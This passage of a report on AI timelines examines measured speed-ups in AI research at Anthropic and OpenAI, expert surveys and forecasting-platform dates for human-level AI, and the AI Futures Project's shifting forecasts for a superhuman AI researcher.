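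Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

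METR saw no bottleneck in computing, data or algorithms that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. The assessment still led several forecasters to move their predicted dates earlier.

### OpenAI's smaller figure

OpenAI published its own measurements in *Research acceleration* on November 18. Its leading models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of the ECI, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. The article compares this with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

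OpenAI's ratio is 1.17, far below Anthropic's 1.9, but the two ratios have different baselines. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while the baseline for OpenAI is the trend for the whole industry's leading models. If OpenAI had been gaining fewer than 14 points a year before August 2025, its speed-up would be larger than 17%. Its ratio is therefore better evidence that progress in the industry's leading models has not doubled in speed than that AI has failed to help OpenAI.

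AI use at OpenAI grew much faster than the index. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using a little over $600 a day of *coding agents* (AI systems that write and run programs over many steps), valued at the prices customers pay. By October the figure was $2,400. This fourfold rise in use did not produce a matching rise in progress. Some effect may come later, since research done in October will mostly improve models that come out in 2027.

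OpenAI also estimated how often agents complete research tasks without help. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates vary widely by type of work.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
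| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so part of the improvement may not come from better models. The results could also understate how much the models improved if researchers give agents harder tasks as they come to trust them.

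People still supply most of the important ideas. Researchers who work on safety or refine models after their initial training said people came up with every main idea behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who work on initial training said they had developed ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with important insights.

Two staff surveys asked about choices similar to the one that defines an SAR. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in one survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In the other, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. At the SAR milestone,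 a company would give up all of that headcount. The answers are hypothetical, but repeating the same question every few months would be a useful way to track how near that milestone is.

### Do the tests overstate what AI can do?

Applying METR's formula to OpenAI's success rates gives a rough time horizon for real research. If the typical tasks in the two ranges take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. It doubled about every five months, which is fast but slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either range. They suggest that agents have got better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

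Naam makes a similar case in more detail. Using OpenAI and Google's published data on real internal tasks, he gets an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, so its match with the rough calculation above is partly luck. The horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

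Part of this gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a generally skilled programmer who is new to the problem. People who already know the project might be as much as ten times as fast, and they are the ones who estimate how long a task would take inside OpenAI. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is three- or fourfold, or about two doublings. At the current doubling rate in METR's data, that is a delay of seven months.

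Naam accepts that exponential growth soon makes up for a fixed gap, but his more important argument is that the gap is widening. OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If this continues, dates based on METR's trend will be too early by a larger margin each year. But four months is a short period, and the changing mix of tasks makes it hard to tell how much of the slow growth is real.

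METR has also tested AI on a research problem where people keep making measurable progress. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, to make the training 1% faster. METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each on the same problem. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made it about 1% and 1.5% faster, while two older models produced no gain distinguishable from random noise.

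METR defines the *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which people and AI achieve equal results. AI achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR estimated the horizon at $3,300 or less for every model, but it considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and newer models may do better. The result fits OpenAI's experience that AI helps with small pieces of research but adds less as the work becomes longer and more difficult.

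### What does a faster pace do to the date of danger?

None of these measures gives the level at which AI becomes dangerous, but a change of pace changes every date that forecasters calculated from the old pace. A dangerous capability that was ten years away at the earlier rate would be 5.3 years away at 1.9 times that rate and 8.5 years away at 1.17 times. If AI's help keeps increasing, the wait will be shorter than either.

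Rodriguez points out that a faster pace also leaves a company less time to check that a model is safe before it starts helping to build the next one. OpenAI's safety and alignment researchers put in 77% more working weeks in September than in January, partly because the company hired more of them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that more research activity does not by itself establish faster science, and that applies to safety research as well. No company publishes an index of how quickly it is getting better at controlling its models.

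## What dates do surveys and forecasting platforms give, and how have they moved?

METR and OpenAI measured progress inside two companies. Survey researchers ask a much wider group, most of whom work elsewhere, when machines will match people, and forecasting platforms put similar questions to anyone who wants to answer. The latest median dates range from 2027 to 2098, partly because people disagree and partly because they are predicting different events.

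### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference to mark fifty years of AI research. The organizers asked the audience for the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said it would never happen. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on AGI gave much earlier dates, with an even chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-level research by 2045.

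Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, collected these earlier polls and ran a larger one. They wrote to about 550 people in four groups and got 170 responses. They used the older definition of HLMI, which requires a machine to match a typical human in most professions. They asked respondents to give the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing.

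Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely it was that, if HLMI existed, some machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty.

| Group | Responses | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% | 90% | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
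| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI scientists | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The combined median of 2040 depends heavily on who replied. People from the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the responses, and their median was also 2040, while the medians of the other three groups were 2048 or 2050. The response rate was 65% among people at those conferences and 10% in the Greek association. Müller and Bostrom had organized one of the AGI conferences and hosted the other.

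The same answers give a mean of 2081, because some people chose dates centuries away. Neither figure includes the people who answered "never", who made up 4% of responses for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date. Analysts have to make choices like these in any survey of AI timelines. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) covers how to make them for the AI Impacts surveys.

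The groups disagreed more about superintelligence than about HLMI. The AGI conference-goers thought superintelligence very likely within thirty years of HLMI, but the median answer among the most-cited scientists was only even odds. If HLMI arrived in 2050, that would mean a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2080. Very few respondents expected the rapid intelligence explosion that Good and Vinge had described.

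### From 2061 to 2042

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the first three surveys had nearly identical questions, which makes changes in the answers easier to interpret. AI Impacts defines HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom do, requiring it to cover every task, so its dates should be later even if respondents have the same view of the technology.

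The 2022 survey had about 700 respondents from two leading AI conferences. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778, whom AI Impacts drew from six conferences and journals. AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024, again drawing from six conferences and journals. It analyzed 1,580 responses but did not publish the results until September 2026.

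Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, lists median dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) of 2061, 2059, 2047 and 2042, from surveys of researchers between 2016 and 2024. The median was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop come from the passage of time, and the other 19 from a change of opinion. These answers do not fit the pattern Müller and Bostrom had remarked on, that AI predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead whenever they are made.

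The largest move came in the fourteen months before October 2023, when the median fell by twelve years. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that period, which probably explains much of the change. The wider sample may also have contributed, since the researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 came from slightly different populations.

### Every task or every occupation?

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, which it calls full automation of labor. The median answer was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The gap between this date and the median for HLMI shrank from 105 years to 69 and then to 56.

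This is hard to make sense of, because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires businesses to adopt the technology as well as engineers to build it. But AI Impacts asked when occupations could be automated, whether or not anyone had automated them, so slow adoption should not affect the answers. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the difference is so large, though the definitions and the form of the questions may contribute.

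AI researchers may think of the tests they run on their models when they read "task", and of surgeons, nurses and judges when they read "occupation". If so, many of them don't have a settled date in mind, and their answers depend partly on how the question is worded, which psychologists call a *framing effect*.

A smaller framing effect appears even when the event is the same. A survey can ask for the year when the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will reach 50%, or it can name a year and ask for the chance of HLMI by then. A consistent forecaster would describe the same spread of dates either way, but a respondent might answer "2045" to the first question and then give only a 30% chance by 2045 to the second. Sarma and colleagues estimate the effect at ten to fifteen years.

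The direction of change depends less on wording than the dates do. Between 2022 and 2024, the median date moved 17 years earlier for all tasks and 66 years earlier for all occupations. The surveys are therefore better evidence of a shift in researchers' expectations toward earlier dates than of any particular year.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, regularly questions the same panel of experts, called LEAP, about AI. In the panel's second round, reported in *Wave 2* (2025), more than half of the 277 experts were economists or policy researchers, and 63 were computer scientists. The panel also includes *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

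The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts collected in April and May 2026 for a demanding version of AGI. It must be a commercial system that outperforms a worker at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the worker's cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

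These are conditional forecasts. Combining the experts' two answers gives

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40,

or a 40% chance by 2050. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 62.5%, which happens in the late 2050s. This is only approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have it for the other.

The AGI question also asked panelists to predict whether most experts would agree that a system qualifies. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticizes FRI over an earlier question about whether AI progress would be "rapid" by 2030. FRI asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid", but described the answer as if it were the probability of rapid progress. Someone who is certain that 20% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 20%, but might see no chance that a majority will choose it. The AGI question avoids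 this mistake because it asks for the probability that more than half will agree. It may still give a later date than the system's arrival, because experts could argue for years about whether the system qualifies.

The panel's shorter-term forecasts suggest that its dates may be too late. Its median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's at 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts expected the best horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and the superforecasters expected this in 2028. Growing from 3.1 to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings, so even at a doubling time of 196 days, the slowest of METR's three, the horizon would reach eight hours around the start of 2027.

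### Metaculus moves later, then earlier

Anyone can enter predictions on the website Metaculus, which combines them and updates the result continuously. It has two long-running questions about AGI, both from 2020. The harder one is about the first "general AI system". Its requirements, according to Longterm Wiki, include passing a very hard Turing test, scoring well on academic and programming tests, and assembling a model Ferrari or something equivalent. The easier one is about a "weakly general" system, which does not need the robotics.

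The largest change was in Metaculus' median date for general AI. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that it moved from the middle of 2057 to October 2031 in about a year. By February 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030.

The dates then began to move later. By August 2025 the median for general AI was July 2032, and by June 2026 it was February 2033. The forecast for Metaculus' easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, also moved later, from December 2026 when checked in December 2024 to June 2028 when checked in June 2026. Both times, weakly general AI was forecast to be two years away.

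By October 26, 2026, both Metaculus dates had moved sharply earlier, to September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. The general AI date was still seven months later than it had been in February 2025. Many individual forecasters also moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026.

Forecasters are still very uncertain. They put a 50% chance on general AI arriving between March 2028 and October 2036, and a 25% chance on it arriving later. These figures predate METR's November 5 assessment of Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes that many people reconsidered their timelines after that assessment.

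On a separate Metaculus question, 357 forecasters expected superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI, a much shorter gap than Müller and Bostrom's respondents expected, even though it starts from an easier milestone. Adding 28 months to the September 2027 date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the date for general AI. The two questions have different forecasters, but the order could also be correct, because a machine might surpass the best humans at intellectual work before any machine can build a model car.

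| When asked | Respondents | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Four groups, 170 responses | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2012–13 | 29 of the most-cited scientists | The same | 2050 |
| 2016 | AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2022 | About 700 AI researchers | Every task | 2059 |
| 2022 | The same survey | Every occupation | 2164 |
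| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Every task | 2047 |
| 2023 | The same survey | Every occupation | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | Every task | 2042 |
| December 2024 | The same survey | Every occupation | 2098 |
| December 2024 | Metaculus | Weakly general AI | December 2026 |
| July 2025 | Metaculus | Weakly general AI | May 2027 |
| June 2026 | Metaculus | Weakly general AI | June 2028 |
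| October 2026 | Metaculus | Weakly general AI | September 2027 |
| February 2025 | Metaculus | General AI, including robotics | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | Metaculus | General AI, including robotics | July 2032 |
| June 2026 | Metaculus | General AI, including robotics | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | Metaculus | General AI, including robotics | November 2030 |
| April–May 2026 | FRI's experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, if they do so before 2100 | 2050 |
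| April–May 2026 | FRI's superforecasters | The same | 2047 |

### Who answers

AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers for its 2024 survey, and only about 10% replied. Those who are excited or worried about AI may be more likely to answer. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underestimate how robust the method is. But even if everyone had replied, the survey would have left out people who don't publish.

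The leading AI companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looks for respondents, and Portfolio reports that their researchers are probably underrepresented in the survey. These researchers have access to the newest models and tend to expect faster progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025, and found that the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth.

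Heads of AI companies give the earliest dates. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a blog summary of the FRI panel's findings, contrasts the experts with industry leaders who predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Surveying more company researchers would therefore probably make the medians earlier. It is less clear whether the medians would be more accurate, since people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to join these companies, and the companies benefit when investors believe such forecasts.

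### Old answers in new reports

AI Impacts published its latest survey results in September 2026, but the respondents had answered 21 months earlier, before seeing anything like the newest models. Between February 2025 and September 2026, the 50% time horizon of leading models (the length of tasks, in human working time, that they complete with 50% reliability) grew from about an hour to about a work week.

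Readers who rely on published surveys can be even further behind. In early 2026, the latest large survey Sarma and colleagues could use was still the one from October 2023. They correctly reported its median of 2047, but AI Impacts had already collected the answers that would give a median of 2042.

Extending the trend is not a reliable way to update the figure. The median for HLMI moved five years earlier in the fourteen months before December 2024, and at that pace it would be about 2033 by December 2026. But researchers who knew they would soon expect HLMI in 2033 should already expect it then. Forecasts on Metaculus have also changed direction within a few months.

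In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The median respondent therefore expected AGI by around 2029. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is far easier than doing every task better and more cheaply. Because the sample is small and the definition is different, the survey can't show how far researchers' views have moved since 2024.

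### From capability to risk

Most of these dates are probably too late to use as estimates of when AI risk will become serious. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines surpassing people at every task, including cooking dinner and repairing roofs, and a system could be dangerous long before that. Metaculus's definition of general AI has a similar problem, since it requires robots that can build a model car.

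A capability date can also be too early if people keep the systems under control. The dates are most useful for estimating how much time people have to prepare, though the automation of AI research may be a better milestone for that.

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In a Cybernews survey, about 26% of respondents thought AI was already capable of recursive self-improvement with little human involvement, another 21% expected this within two years, and 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years.

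## Why do some forecasters expect AI research to be automated in 2027, and why do others not?

The AI Futures Project publishes its members' forecasts every few months with their reasons, so its dates are easier to examine than those from surveys, which rarely record what changed researchers' minds. The forecasts concern the automation of AI research, the milestone that worried most of Field and colleagues' interviewees. In November 2026, every forecaster in the project's latest update thought a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. Other people who follow AI closely put the chance much lower.

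### *AI 2027* and its authors' dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The clumsy AI agents of mid-2025 become good programmers and speed up AI research, and in 2027 AI systems take over the research itself. The story then splits into two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race". Before publication, the team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

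Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, called it roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. That implies about a 20% chance that events move faster. Kokotajlo's median estimate moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, but they kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely single year and changing it would have been inconvenient.

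The table shows median forecasts by Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland for when AGI will arrive. It is based on records that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026 and on the project's later updates. The project now equates AGI with *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI), a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What moved them |
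|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – | Inferred from the 30% chance Kokotajlo gave for 2040 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – | He raised that chance to 40% |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – | This date was for the point of no return |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | Lifland suspected that people in AI safety were biased toward early dates |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 | Kokotajlo joined OpenAI; Lifland had underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge |
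| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland thinks it was probably GPT-4 and Cotra's earlier date |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Lifland spent time around people with earlier dates |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | Early results from the team's first model, and high scores on a test of AI research engineering |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo accepted an argument about the gap between tests and real work; Lifland saw the model's final results |
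| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland corrected errors in the model and saw evidence that AI could slow programmers down; Kokotajlo talked with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress was slower than in the scenario; a new model gave later dates |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished AI Futures Model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons and better coding agents |
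| November 2026 | 35–65% chance by the end of 2027 | The same range | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The November range covers all the authors. The April dates come from subtracting a year and a half, which is how far the team said its medians had moved.

Most of the large changes came before the team had any model. Kokotajlo's median fell by about 40 years between 2018 and November 2020, though the two figures were for different events. Lifland says he has forgotten why he changed his mind in January and mid-2024. Spending time with people who expect AGI soon also provides only weak evidence about the technology, and he had guarded against that influence in 2021.

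After *AI 2027* came out, both men moved their forecasts later for about nine months and then earlier again. People who update on new evidence should sometimes reverse direction, so this pattern counts slightly in their favor. The size of the November change, however, suggests that their earlier forecasts were too confident.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model, which the team introduced at the end of 2025, simulates a leading AI company's research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe the version they used in August. It works roughly like this:

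1. The model tracks effective computing, the combination of hardware and better algorithms that Cotra's critics also used. In August the team matched it to 161 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), rising by 15 points a year.
2. The forecaster estimates how much effective computing it takes to reach an automated coder, which the company would sooner keep than its software engineers.
3. As effective computing approaches that level, AI does more of the coding, and researchers can run their experiments sooner.
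4. AI also gains *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results.
5. Faster and better research improves the algorithms, which raises effective computing and starts the cycle again.

Research taste matters because even a company with unlimited free code would have a limited number of chips for experiments, and a researcher who picks better experiments gets more from the same chips. Lifland assumes the best researcher's taste is worth about four times the median researcher's. The forecasters also have to estimate how fast AI's taste improves as effective computing grows, which Kokotajlo puts at 3 on the model's scale and Lifland at 2.3.

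The team runs the model many times with different values for such quantities to produce a spread of dates. Running it once with each quantity at its median can give a very different date. Each forecaster then adjusts the result for whatever the model omits. In August, for example, Lifland moved his automated-coder date later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He also forecast faster progress after that date, because the model leaves out the help AI might give in designing and making chips.

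An August change weakened the feedback by accounting for training time, which the earlier version had ignored. A better training algorithm doesn't help until the company trains a new model with it, so including this delay made very fast intelligence explosions less likely.

### Dating the automated coder

When the feedback becomes strong depends largely on the second step. At first the team used METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. According to the AI Futures Project, in April Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that horizon from three years of human work at 80% reliability to one year, because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. At his four-month doubling time, that change alone makes the forecast date a little over six months earlier.

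In August the team added a method based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Reaching 20 would therefore take log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take 21 months, which gives May 2028. Each of the other rows changes one of his guesses.

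| Assumption | Doublings | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now is 1.2, the top of METR's measured range | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 1.04, the bottom of that range | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| The doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| The needed uplift is 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

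The shorter doubling time also comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That would imply a doubling about every two months, but Claude Mythos Preview, released during that period, was above Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them. If they exaggerate by the same factor each time, the estimated growth is still roughly right, but if growing enthusiasm has made them exaggerate more, the real doubling time is longer.

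METR's figures may also be too low because programmers who thought AI would help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

The third method uses revenue to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in ECI, so the team guesses how much the company would be earning when it has an automated coder and estimates when revenue will reach that level. But companies can also earn more by selling a larger share of their computing power, so revenue may rise without a matching rise in capability.

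Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* weakens that agreement as evidence, because the team says in a footnote that it may have chosen its estimates to fit its existing views. The members tried to set their estimates before looking at the results, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's answer before setting his uplift estimates.

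| When | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Their medians in August were just over two years apart, but the dates by which they gave the milestone a 90% chance were April 2030 and October 2070. Lifland, who gave the later date, took seriously the possibility that the whole approach was wrong and the milestone was decades away. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had a median of January 2029. He thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%.

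### What changed in November

Less than three months later, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes this to mean that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Using METR's benchmark figure of 1.9 instead of a full doubling gives about 1.6.

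Speeding up research by a factor of 1.7 requires making each employee much more than 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power for experiments.

The estimate put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. It also conflicted with the team's model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a multiplier of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. The team wrote that it could not reach strong conclusions about why the model was wrong, and that it had published quickly and might have made other errors. It used several methods to estimate a new date for the SAR.

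| Method | Date for an SAR | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Assumes that the pace stays at its new level |
| Extend employees' reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Employees may exaggerate |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work that AI does at each level of independence | Late 2027 | Ignores any further acceleration |
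| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI was already helping a year ago |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | Assumes that better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion |
| Filter the runs of the AI Futures Model | Median of February 2027 | Relies on a model that had just failed |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic, and several depend on METR's conclusions or on what Anthropic's employees say about themselves. If those are wrong, several of the dates would change at once.

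If the team runs its model 10,000 times and only 400 runs have AI speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, filtering means discarding the other 9,600 and checking when the 400 reach an SAR. In a typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026 and was not far from the best researchers' level.

The team then required the runs to also match an estimate that AI multiplied the pace by only 1.2 in May. This made the SAR arrive later, because runs that met only the November condition had typically been growing even faster. Filtering is a reasonable way to use new evidence if one of the model's possible histories is right. But when fewer than one run in 25 passes, the model is more likely to be missing something, and the surviving runs may also be wrong about the future.

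The estimate of 1.7 is also uncertain. If the overall speed-up were 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, AI's multiplier would be about 1.2, which would be much less surprising under the August model. Filtering for 1.7 alone ignores this possibility, so the February 2027 median is probably too early even if the model is sound.

Instead of simply adopting that median, Lifland and colleagues say only that an SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's forecast moved about a year earlier, since his median for an SAR in August was the end of 2028. Lifland's moved at least two years earlier, since in August he had not expected even an automated coder until January 2030.

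#### Only if nobody slows down

All these dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August the team admitted that its supporting documents had implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of its members had explicitly assumed there would be none. Some of the older dates in the first table may therefore rest on slightly different assumptions.

By the November update, this condition was in real doubt. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had supported Dario Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would leave their forecast untested.

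### People who moved part of the way

Mowshowitz thinks the AI Futures Project changed its forecast in the right direction but by too much. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028.

He also thinks METR's report should not have changed people's minds so much, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The companies' claims deserved less trust than an outside investigation, so forecasters had some reason to wait. But six weeks earlier, Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

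Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, used to be more skeptical. In a June 2025 essay, he estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI could learn on the job as easily as a person. He argued that without that ability, a model can't build up knowledge of a particular workplace the way a new employee does. According to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, he now predicts that by 2030 AI systems will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

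In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintains that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He calls it naive to conclude that GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. One reader, who used AI every day at work and was not seeing anything like what Patel described, asked whether Patel had a real job in which he did the same. Patel and the reader could both be right, because the best internal models are not for sale and AI is better suited to well-defined coding tasks than to most office work.

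The economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil remains further from Kokotajlo's forecast. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's estimate is equivalent to odds of 1 to 4, so evidence that is four times as likely if such an explosion is coming as if it is not should be enough to bring him to even odds.

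Kokotajlo's and Erdil's predictions for 2027 may provide some evidence. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, expects AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. If AI can't do these things by the end of 2027, Kokotajlo's forecast is very likely wrong. If it can, Erdil's short-term forecast will have been accurate, but the disagreement about superintelligence will remain unresolved.

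### Does automated research depend on the outside world?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. After a new method is invented, businesses still have to build products around it, reorganize their work and find out where it fails, and they must be especially careful where a mistake could kill someone.

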